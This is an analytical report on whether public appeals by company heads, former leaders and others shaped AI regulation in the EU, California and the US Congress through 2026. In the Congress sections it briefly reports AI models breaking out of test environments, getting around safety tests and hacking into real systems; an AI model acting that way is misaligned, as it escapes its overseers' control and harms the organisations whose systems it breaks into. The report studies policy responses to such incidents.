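The compromise reached in December 2023 dropped most of the duties that the Parliament had wanted. It kept transparency rules for general-purpose models and added further duties for those trained with the most computing power. Mensch had argued that the Act should not regulate models at all, but he called the result "perfectly manageable for us". This episode is better evidence of influence than the open letter, because the companies asked for something specific, met the officials responsible, and saw their governments argue for it.

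France and Germany may still have wanted the same thing for their own reasons. In April 2023, before most of the meetings, an internal memo at the German economy ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because of the media attention. Politicians who hoped for a national AI champion had an obvious motive to protect one from regulation. O may have supplied arguments for a policy that Macron already favoured. Corporate Europe Observatory thinks the start-ups were decisive, but it set out to expose lobbying, and evidence that the governments had already decided would weaken its case.

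### The appeal for a two-year delay

Some companies sought to delay parts of the Act after it became law. On 3 July 2025 the heads of 46 European companies and associations, including Airbus, Siemens, Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML, published an open letter to Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. They wanted a two-year "clock-stop" on the rules for general-purpose models and on those for high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants (Kroet, 2025, *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*). The first set of rules was due to apply that August and the second in August 2026.

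The Commission refused the next day. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said "there is no stop the clock, there is no grace period", according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 as planned.

By November the Commission had changed its mind and proposed postponing the high-risk rules. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to apply. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, a delay of 16 months. For AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The executives therefore got part of one of their two requests, about a year after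 being flatly refused.

The amendment may not have been a result of the letter. The Commission had opened a consultation on the high-risk rules in June 2025, before the letter, and was already considering changes to them. The Polish government proposed delaying parts of the Act, as the EU had delayed its sustainability rules, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The US government and American technology companies were also lobbying for a delay, according to China Daily. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, which would have made the original date hard to keep even if no executive had complained.

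The letter may have made the delay easier to defend, because European manufacturers had joined American technology companies in asking for it. Showing that it had a larger effect would require evidence from inside the Commission, such as a draft that changed after the letter arrived.

### Comparing the six cases

| Case | Speakers | Request | Outcome | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
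| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Berg and other biologists | A voluntary pause and a conference | Scientists complied; NIH guidelines, but no federal law | Scientists feared for their own safety and would have been careful anyway |
| SB 1047, 2024 | For: Hinton, Bengio, Musk, actors. Against: OpenAI, Meta, Pelosi | Sign or veto the bill | Veto | Newsom disliked the text, whoever opposed it |
| SB 53, 2025 | The governor's expert group; Anthropic | Disclosure rules for large developers | Signed after cuts | Wiener would have returned with a weaker bill anyway |
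| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | For: Sacks, Microsoft, Meta. Against: Republican governors, Amodei | Keep or remove the ban | Removed, 99–1 | Senators were protecting their states' laws and grants |
| Foundation models, 2023 | O, Mistral, Aleph Alpha | Regulate uses and not models | Lighter duties on models | France and Germany already wanted national AI champions |
| Delay of the AI Act, 2025–26 | 46 heads of European companies and associations | Two more years | 12 to 16 months for high-risk rules; none for general-purpose models | Late standards and pressure from governments |

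In all six cases the speakers asked for something specific, so being specific can't explain why some succeeded and others failed. It does seem to help in a more limited way, because a negotiator can grant part of a precise request but not part of a vague one, such as a call for "guardrails". Anthropic got many of the amendments it suggested to SB 1047, and the European executives got 16 of the 24 months they had asked for.

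Access to politicians seems to matter more than fame. O knew the French president, Li's group had a commission from the governor, and the Republican governors belonged to the same party as the senators they needed. Hinton and Hamill are much better known than any member of the expert group, but the governor hadn't asked them to design a law. Access didn't guarantee success, though. Microsoft, Meta and the US president's own advisers had influence in the White House but lost in the Senate, where four members could defeat them.

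This suggests that the people who can block a measure matter most. Newsom could stop a Californian bill by himself, and France and Germany could nearly stop a European one. A speaker may win by persuading only the person with the veto, and fails without that person even if everyone else agrees. This usually favours opponents of regulation, but the proposed ban on state laws put them at a disadvantage, because the companies needed Congress to pass it and their opponents needed only a few senators to refuse.

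These patterns are plausible, but six cases can't establish them. Even if each case is rated only high or low on specificity, access and control of a veto, there are eight possible combinations, more than the number of cases. Several of the factors also occur together. The people with access tended to ask for modest changes, which might have succeeded without that access.

The cases are also not independent. SB 53 exists partly because SB 1047 failed, and both European cases concern the same Act. If Newsom is unusually responsive to technology companies, or the Commission was unusually worried about competitiveness, each would have affected two of the outcomes in the table.

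The choice of cases is another problem, because all of them are well known and ended in an observable decision. They exclude the many public calls that never led to a bill, which makes such calls look more influential than they are. They also exclude the federal bills of late 2026, which Congress had not yet decided on. There may be an opposite bias as well, because if a famous person privately persuaded legislators not to write a bill, there would be no case to study.

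A stronger test would take every AI bill introduced in the state legislatures in one year, record who endorsed each one before anyone knew whether it would become law, and compare bills with similar texts and sponsors. It would still be imperfect, because famous people don't pick bills at random. Musk and Hollywood actors endorsed SB 1047 when it was already close to reaching the governor, and a bill that gets that far has a better chance than most of becoming law, whether or not famous people support it.

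## Former heads of government and the call for international rules

A treaty binds only the states that join it. Former presidents and prime ministers seem well placed to persuade governments to join, because they know many of the people who decide. Juan Manuel Santos, president of Colombia until 2018, now chairs the Elders, the group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded in 2007. He could probably speak to a serving president directly. He also knows how to negotiate with an enemy, having made peace with Colombia's largest guerrilla army, and he can offend an ally without risking an election.

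But when Santos left office, he lost the automatic authority to sign treaties for Colombia. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives that authority to presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers, who don't have to show proof of it. He also no longer had a budget to offer reluctant countries money or a ministry to draft the text. A former president's contacts at home are less useful when a rival is in power, and Santos's successor, Iván Duque, had campaigned against his peace agreement.

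Former leaders can still bring officials together. In September 2026 the Elders co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office, the Red Cross and the Future of Life Institute. At the forum, ministers and UN officials called on states to start negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons that November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

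### The Red Lines call and its deadline

On 22 September 2025, as the UN General Assembly met in New York, more than 200 people published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. A red line here is a use or behaviour of AI that every country would prohibit, such as letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons. The nonprofits French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society manage the campaign.

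The first signatories included ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state, Santos and Mary Robinson of Ireland, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister, also signed, as did senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not the heads of those companies. A few signatories still held elected office, such as Scott Wiener in California and Brando Benifei, who co-led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act. These legislators could vote on laws but could not commit a country to a treaty.

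The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to have them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers gave examples, including a ban on systems that copy themselves without human permission, but wrote that the campaign did not endorse any specific red lines.

The organisers' plan was more modest than the text. They hoped that states would endorse some first red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, and that a UN meeting in Geneva in July would produce a fuller list. The General Assembly would then invite negotiations, or a group of willing states would launch them, by the end of 2026. On that schedule, treaty talks would only be starting when the signatories wanted an agreement already in force. Even this plan was ambitious compared with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the organisers cited as a precedent. The convention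 opened for signature in January 1993, after years of negotiation, and took effect in April 1997.

Transformer predicted at the launch that the call would probably change little, largely because of American opposition. President Trump confirmed that opposition a year later in his speech to the General Assembly, where he rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

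The organisers describe more encouraging results. They have worked with diplomats from over twenty countries and held six workshops in five countries, and a UNESCO research network has set up a group on red lines. Their list of developments since the launch also includes leaders who have supported binding international guardrails, but one of them, Pope Francis, died in April 2025, five months before the launch. The list shows that the idea has prominent supporters, but not that the call persuaded them.

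Other signs of uptake have a similar weakness. The Future Society's *2025 Athens Roundtable Report* describes participants building on the Red Lines call, but The Future Society helps run that campaign. A more independent sign came in September 2026, when the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for common safety limits (Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026)). But he may not have got the idea from the campaign, because Chinese and Western scientists had already proposed red lines for AI in 2024.

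With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not reached the agreement. On 23 November, at the end of a summit in Barbados, UN secretary-general António Guterres was still asking member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Even if they meet that deadline, they will be nearly eleven months behind the Red Lines timetable, and a framework for managing risks may not prohibit anything.

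### The Elders' declaration

The Elders made their own appeal on 27 March 2026, in *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*. Five of its 16 signatories were former presidents or prime ministers: Santos, Robinson, Gro Harlem Brundtland of Norway, Helen Clark of New Zealand and Elbegdorj Tsakhia of Mongolia. The other 11 were mostly AI researchers and other academics. Seven of the 16, including Santos, Robinson and Yoshua Bengio, had also signed the Red Lines call.

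The signatories rejected the arguments that AI moves too fast to regulate, that companies will regulate themselves, and that competition between countries matters more than public safety. They wanted urgent action on military AI, surveillance, misinformation, and data centres' use of electricity and water. These concerns are much broader than the Red Lines campaign's. The signatories' only procedural request was for a more inclusive global dialogue in which the UN would have an essential role. They set no deadline and proposed no draft rule or institution, so a government could welcome all their requests without changing anything.

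### What serving leaders asked for

Six months later, on 21 September 2026, Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched a call by leaders who could sign for their countries. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories representing 20 countries and the European Commission, including Friedrich Merz of Germany, Mark Carney of Canada and Ursula von der Leyen of the Commission. By the next day, the number of countries was 21, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

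| | Red Lines call | Elders' declaration | Call for Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 22 September 2025 | 27 March 2026 | 21 September 2026 |
| Signatories at launch | Over 200, including former presidents and Nobel laureates | 16, including five former presidents or prime ministers | 22 serving leaders and ministers |
| Main request | International prohibitions with enforcement | Urgent national action and a wider global dialogue | Testing before release, shared incident reports, a possible international institution |
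| Deadline | End of 2026 | None | None |

The leaders' requests are milder than one might expect given their offices. They called on companies to develop safety protocols "including mandatory pre-deployment testing" but left unclear who would make the testing mandatory. A prime minister who wants to compel companies to test their models can propose a law, and the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them. The leaders also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards and verify compliance, which would not commit them to creating one.

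One reason for the mildness is that the companies are mostly in countries that had not signed. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not done so by 22 September. When the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal changes, he replied that Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic tool it had, since a few companies in a few countries lead the research (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026), in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*).

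Still, the September call is better evidence of what its signatories think than a similar statement from the Elders would be. Santos risks little by annoying the US government, but Støre and Carney lead countries that depend on American trade and military protection, and Trump's hostility to AI regulation was already well known.

### Did the earlier calls lead to this one?

Former leaders called for international rules before serving leaders acted, so their calls may have influenced the serving leaders. If so, the later text, the people behind it or the meetings that produced it should show some trace of those calls.

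The text shows none. Its signatories refer to warnings from "leading scientists and executives" and to incidents in which AI systems got around safety tests and broke into real computer systems. They welcome "recently launched initiatives" without naming any.

The content does overlap. The Red Lines organisers suggested a verification body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and Støre made the same comparison at his launch. But OpenAI's leaders had proposed something similar in May 2023, and by 2026 the comparison was common.

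The two groups have several personal connections. Støre worked for Brundtland when she was prime minister of Norway, and was later her chief of staff at the World Health Organization. Two other signatories of the Elders' declaration, Philip Thigo and Kate Crawford, had official roles under leaders who signed in September. Thigo is Kenya's special envoy on technology, and Crawford sits on the Spanish prime minister's AI council. Any of them could have passed the idea on, but there is no evidence that they did. International diplomacy is a small field, so almost any two groups of this size will have some acquaintances in common.

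The meetings are better documented, and the evidence suggests that other people prompted them. On 16 September, Støre told the Norwegian news agency NTB that he had contacted colleagues abroad because he found it very thought-provoking that the heads of three of the largest American AI companies were warning about developments in their own firms. He added that governments would have stepped in if three arms manufacturers had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026)). The three company heads were Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk.

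European leaders came up with the plan for a joint appeal at a dinner in Rovaniemi, in northern Finland, about a week before the launch, according to Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026). They were there for a summit on Arctic security on 13 and 14 September (The Barents Observer's *Støre heads to Rovaniemi for Arctic security talks*). Støre and Stubb agreed to lead the effort and spent the following days on the phone. The short preparation and the unrelated purpose of the summit suggest that the statement was not the planned result of a year-long campaign.

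Støre's remarks are unusually direct evidence that a public warning influenced a head of government, but the warning came from company leaders. The incidents mentioned in the text may have mattered just as much by making the executives easier to believe. The earlier calls may have made the idea of international oversight more familiar, an influence that would leave no record. On the available evidence, however, the calls by former and serving leaders look like separate responses to the same technology.

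The September call did have some visible influence. On 9 November, President Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call, which six governments and ten AI companies signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the September call among the efforts that laid its groundwork, along with the G7 meeting in Evian where company heads had proposed a standards body. It doesn't mention the Red Lines call or the Elders. Norway also announced that frontier AI safety would be its main focus when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027 (Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026)). Former leaders can only ask a serving government to put an item on such an agenda.

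The Paris signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public store of results. France had not signed the September call, and only five of the countries that had also signed this one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft joined, while Google, Meta, China and the United States did not. CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak, and it sets no shared limits on risk, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian government's version does not.

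### Blair and Hague on AI in Britain

A former leader may have more influence at home, where one government can act alone. In 2023 Tony Blair, a former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader and foreign secretary, published two reports through Blair's institute. They had good access to Rishi Sunak's government, since Sunak had succeeded Hague as MP for Richmond in Yorkshire. Because they came from opposing parties, their support could also protect Sunak from some partisan criticism.

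In February they asked the government to put technology at the centre of its work, buy far more computing power and develop AI systems under British control. In June they proposed a national laboratory called Sentinel, which would test advanced AI and become the "brain" of a British and eventually an international regulator. The government took several similar steps that year.

| Date in 2023 | Blair and Hague | The government |
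|---|---|---|
| 7 February | | Creates a department for science, innovation and technology |
| 22 February | First report | |
| March | | Announces a taskforce on foundation models and about £900 million for computing |
| 24 April | | Gives the taskforce £100 million |
| 7 June | | Announces a global summit on AI safety |
| 13 June | Second report, proposing Sentinel | |
| 26 October | | Announces the AI Safety Institute |

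These dates limit how much credit the two men can be given. The new department came before their first report, and the summit announcement came before their second. The money for computing came three weeks after they asked for it, but followed a review that the government had commissioned in 2022. A government led by Blair's own party, Labour, shelved much of that spending in August 2024.

If Blair and Hague influenced policy, the AI Safety Institute is the most likely example. It came four months after they proposed Sentinel and did much of what they had in mind, testing advanced models inside government. But it grew out of the taskforce, which already existed. Sunak had also announced the day before their second report that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain early access to their models for safety research. The government left out Sentinel's role as the core of a regulator,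 which was the part of the proposal most clearly Blair and Hague's own. They may have encouraged officials to move faster or build something larger, but showing this would take internal documents that mention their report.

### Four retired statesmen against nuclear weapons

The campaign against nuclear weapons has a longer record. On 4 January 2007, four retired American officials called in The Wall Street Journal for a world without such weapons. George Shultz and Henry Kissinger had been Republican secretaries of state, William Perry a Democratic secretary of defence, and Sam Nunn the Democratic chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee. None had led a government, but all had helped run the policy they now wanted to end. Their proposed steps included shrinking arsenals, ratifying the treaty banning nuclear tests, and halting the production of bomb material worldwide.

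Scholars of arms control generally credit the article with making abolition a respectable subject in Washington, where officials had tended to leave it to peace activists. Retired statesmen in Britain and Germany published similar appeals in 2008 and 2009. But Harold Brown, a former defence secretary, and John Deutch, a former director of the CIA, dismissed the goal as a fantasy in November 2007, in the same newspaper as the original article.

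Barack Obama, who later made his own call on AI, adopted the goal as a presidential candidate and set it out as president in a speech in Prague in April 2009. The next month he met the four men at the White House and said they had helped inspire his policies. His statement is stronger evidence of influence than a quotation in a bill, but he had long leaned that way. He wrote about the movement against nuclear weapons as a student in 1983 and worked on securing loose weapons as a senator. The article probably made it politically safer for him to advocate a view he already held.

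The political cover was most useful in the Senate. New START, a treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, needed the support of two thirds of the senators voting. It passed in December 2010 by 71 votes to 26. Thirteen Republicans voted for it, and it needed at least seven of them to pass. Three weeks earlier, Kissinger, Shultz and three other former Republican secretaries of state had publicly urged ratification. The rival explanation is that Obama won the votes by promising about $85 billion over ten years to modernise the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads.

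Most of the other steps never happened. The Senate has not ratified the test ban, and Russia withdrew its own ratification in 2023. Negotiations on bomb material have not begun. New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and every nuclear-armed state is modernising its weapons. The four men helped to change what an American president could say and may have helped to change one vote in the Senate, but they could not change the goals of Russia, China or later American presidents.

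The appeal was also more surprising than anything the Elders have published on AI. Kissinger had made his name in 1957 with a book on how a limited nuclear war might be fought, so his support for abolition was news. Few people would be surprised if Robinson, a former UN human rights chief, asked for stronger international rules. The closer parallel on AI is a company head who warns about his own product. Støre said a warning of that kind had made him pick up the phone.

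In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined it. The Red Lines organisers cite the treaty as proof that middle powers can create binding law when the largest military powers refuse to take part. The countries behind the September call could adopt a similar treaty on AI, but without the United States and China, it would not bind the governments with direct authority over most of the leading developers.

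## Did the warnings of September 2026 change what Congress did?

Within about a week in September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned over the danger of AI, the heads of three AI companies agreed that development should slow down, and Barack Obama called for regulation. Congress was already considering several AI bills, and it didn't need a treaty to regulate OpenAI or Anthropic, because both are American companies. So if prominent people can change federal AI law by speaking out, this was a good opportunity.

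### Evidence that can sink a claim, and evidence that can clinch it

The influence of the executives' statements is hard to measure because nobody can observe what Congress would have done if the executives had kept quiet. It is also unclear which other events to exclude from that hypothetical. If the executives spoke up partly because the researcher had resigned, a hypothetical that excludes only their statements still includes his resignation and much of the alarm.

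Researchers who use process tracing make the comparison indirectly, by working out what evidence each version of events would have left behind. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named two of the tests they use. A claim must pass a *hoop test* to survive, but passing proves little. For example, a murder suspect must have been in the city that night to be guilty, but so were many innocent people. Passing a *smoking-gun test* nearly proves a claim, but failing it only slightly weakens the claim. A suspect found standing over the body with a smoking gun is almost certainly guilty, but most murderers aren't caught that way, so the lack of such evidence does little to clear a suspect.

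Timing is the simplest hoop test for a public call. A speech on Saturday can't have caused a negotiation that was already under way on Thursday. A smoking gun might be a dated note in which a senator's aide writes that the senator wants an audit clause because of what Dario Amodei said.

Bayes' theorem shows how differently the two tests work. The example below uses invented numbers and starts from a 50% chance that the claim is true.

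| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | New probability if the evidence turns up | New probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 0.20 | 0.01 | 95% | 45% |

Legislators' own explanations usually don't prove that a warning changed what they did, because a senator who has wanted a bill for three years will cite that week's news in support of it.

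### From the July incident to the December bills

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Roll Call reports a draft AI bill by Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| July | An OpenAI model breaks out of its test environment; AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 23 July | Obernolte introduces the FRONTIER Act |
| By 10 September | Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigns; news breaks of Senate talks on an AI safety bill |
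| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown; Sam Altman and Elon Musk agree |
| 13 September | President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson play down the need for new rules |
| 14 September | Obama issues his statement; Trump calls the danger a hoax; Senate Majority Leader John Thune supports some "guardrails" |
| 29 September | The Senate talks are at a standstill; White House accord and executive order |
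| 3 November | Midterm elections, after which Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January |
| 19 November | Three House members publish an outline of the SAFE AI Act |
| By 4 December | A draft of the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act are all public |

The July incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Within days, House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). In August, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted the FRONTIER Act to include language on containing AI models because of the same incident (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

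Coxon resigned in early September, saying that people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that alarm grew after his resignation and that AI-related shares fell worldwide on 14 September, the first trading day after the executives spoke. Amodei had said that the industry should slow down to give safety measures time to catch up. He was mainly addressing his own industry and didn't single out a bill.

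The next day, Trump accepted the idea of some guardrails but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", according to the Associated Press' *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). On Monday he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Johnson thought companies could regulate themselves and feared that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

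The two most powerful Republicans in Congress, Johnson and Thune, reacted differently to the same warnings. Thune, who leads the Republicans in the Senate, told reporters that "Congress has a job to do," though he wanted a "light touch" and thought some people were always describing the worst case. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) noted that Thune had worked on AI legislation for years, whereas Johnson said he had never used an AI chatbot.

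### What each proposal would do

The bill that Thune was discussing with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, would have created a duty of care, requiring developers to take reasonable precautions against catastrophic harm. The commerce secretary could have demanded proof and sent government auditors to test the products. Negotiators also considered letting the government block a model's release, with a role for the federal courts, and barring states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

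The other proposals had published texts or outlines. They differ on who tests a model, who sets the standard it has to meet, and whether the government can stop its release.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Josh Hawley, Republican; Richard Blumenthal, Democrat) | Make developers of the most powerful models submit them to the Energy Department for testing before release | Introduced in autumn 2025; its sponsors were still asking for a vote in September 2026 |
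| FRONTIER Act, July version | Require transparency, incident reports and, from larger developers, independent audits; override some state laws | Introduced as H.R. 9925; had not reached the House floor by mid-September |
| Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz bill | Create a duty of care, with federal testing and possibly a power to block models | Not agreed by 29 September |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Make a federal centre track AI systems that develop other AI systems | Proposed in the House |
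| SAFE AI Act | Put government evaluators inside AI companies, set binding safety standards and make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model | Proposed by Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Require evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Published by Trahan; Obernolte is not formally a sponsor |

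The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). California's SB 53 uses the same threshold. According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, large developers (those with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years) would also have had to publish a safety framework, register and pay for an annual audit. The bill also included an emergency power.

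Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three proposals under consideration in December in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and his co-authors consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, because government staff would themselves test models, even before a company used them internally.

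In their view, it is also the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that evaluates AI models, could require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow, and could in effect ban fully automated AI research. But most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, a long time in this field. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately.

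### Did the executives' warnings move Congress?

The strongest version of this claim, that the executives got Congress to start work on frontier AI, fails the hoop test because the Senate talks were already news on 10 September, two days before Amodei's appeal. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that day that senators might introduce a bill the following week. On 11 September, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) described both the duty of care and the proposed power to block models, so the executives can't have been the source of either idea.

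House committees had also approved 11 AI bills over the summer, before the warnings, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Even the Senate bill revived a similar one that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress.

The timing is consistent with a weaker version of the claim, that the executives sped up work already under way. Thune spoke to Klobuchar about their bill on the Saturday night after Amodei's appeal. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the "doomsday warnings" had revived older proposals, including the FRONTIER Act and a bill by Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran to require a "kill switch" in powerful models. But Solender dates the new activity from the public warnings that current and former employees of Anthropic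 and OpenAI had begun making before the chief executives joined in.

If the executives did speed up the Senate bill, the effect was too small to get it introduced. On 11 September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) was already reporting disputes over how far the bill should go. Five days later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window to act before the midterms as "essentially shut". By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the weeks between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The executives may have kept the talks from collapsing sooner, but nothing in the public record suggests that they did.

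The executives agreed on slowing down but not on the bill itself, so a senator who wanted to do what they asked would have had no shared position on it to follow. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate talks, while Anthropic, many Democrats and AI safety groups worried that the result would let the industry police itself.

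Legislators' stated reasons point more often to incidents and employees than to chief executives.

| Who | What they were supporting | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Erin Houchin, Republican | FRONTIER Act, July | The model that broke out of its developer's test environment that week |
| People close to the Senate talks | Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz bill | Largely Coxon's resignation |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | A vote on their testing bill, September | Groups of AI agents hacking into public websites and systems |
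| Sponsors of the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Their bill | The "Pacing the Frontier" statement |
| Sara Jacobs, Democrat | SAFE AI Act, November | Models breaking out of tests and hacking other companies |
| Don Beyer, Democrat | SAFE AI Act, November | Recent incidents and "the growing chorus of warnings from experts" |

Houchin's explanation shows why such statements need checking. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had clearly been working on the bill before the incident, though her remark in a press release collected by Capitol Releases makes it sound like a response. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) had described an earlier version on 4 June, about seven weeks before. The incident may still have helped the sponsors win support for the bill.

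The claim about Coxon has a similar problem, because it comes from anonymous sources who spoke to the news site Semafor, as LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Senators may well have returned to the subject because he resigned. But negotiators are unlikely to have designed a duty of care and a procedure for the courts in a few days, so he probably revived a bill they already had in some form. Giving up his job to make the warning was also evidence that he was sincere, which could explain why it mattered to people who had heard AI executives talk about catastrophe for three years.

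The evidence of influence is strongest for the July statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act "responds directly" to the statement, which by then had more than 1,300 signatories, including chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists. The signatories wanted the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, and the bill would make CAISI track how well AI systems can do AI research. This is nearly conclusive evidence that a public call produced a bill. The bill is modest, though, since monitoring a technology is much easier for companies to accept than limiting it.

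The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth in AI abilities match the July statement and Amodei's appeal more loosely. If the warnings had affected what legislators wrote, one would expect this kind of change. But the sponsors didn't credit either call when they announced the bill, and legislators worried by the summer's incidents could have arrived at the same idea on their own.

Rozen mentioned the government auditors in her report two days after Amodei spoke, but not in her report the day before he spoke. Senators may have added them to the bill over that weekend, or Rozen's sources may have told her more the second time. Dated drafts of the Senate bill would be better evidence, because they would show when the auditors were added.

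### Did Obama move Democrats?

Obama made his views known at least twice. In the week before his statement of 14 September, he said at an event with Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, that he would campaign on AI. He suggested that candidates present plans for safety and for protecting children, and concrete ideas about which jobs AI might displace.

Jeffries soon called on the industry to "slow down the pace of development". Obama's advice could have prompted this, since it came first and Jeffries almost certainly knew about it. But his request sounds more like Amodei's appeal than Obama's list, and he made it around the same weekend as Amodei made his. As an example of his party's work on AI, Jeffries cited Trahan, who had been negotiating her bill since at least June.

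Other prominent Democrats had also taken positions in line with Obama's before his statement, so he can't have converted them. Klobuchar was negotiating with Cruz and Thune, Blumenthal had sponsored a testing bill for a year, and Subramanyam had spent August trying to strengthen the FRONTIER Act. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* shows that Blumenthal's bill was already demanding in 2025, with compulsory testing for any developer above a computing threshold.

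Obama may have encouraged Democrats to go further on AI or to talk about it more. In early October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. On the same day, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Obama had recommended roughly this, that the party have plans to show voters. Yet Cantwell had argued for strong federal standards and independent testing in the Senate on 15 September, and had given the negotiators feedback before that. Obama's statement came only a day before her Senate remarks, so it had very little time to change her mind.

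Klobuchar, Jacobs and Beyer didn't mention Obama when they gave reasons for their proposals. Their silence isn't strong evidence that he didn't influence them, because a Democrat looking for Republican votes would have good reason not to name him. He also had little room to raise support among Democratic voters, because most already favoured regulation and party cues usually have modest effects.

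Polls could test for an effect on how much Democrats cared about the issue, but only if pollsters asked Democrats and Republicans the same question just before and just after 14 September. Even then, the executives' statements two days earlier could also explain a change. Lundgren and Tallberg's survey of December 2025, in which support did not differ by ideology, offers a baseline. But a gap between the parties in a later poll would not show who had caused it, because that autumn's campaign advertisements, security incidents and posts by the president could also have contributed.

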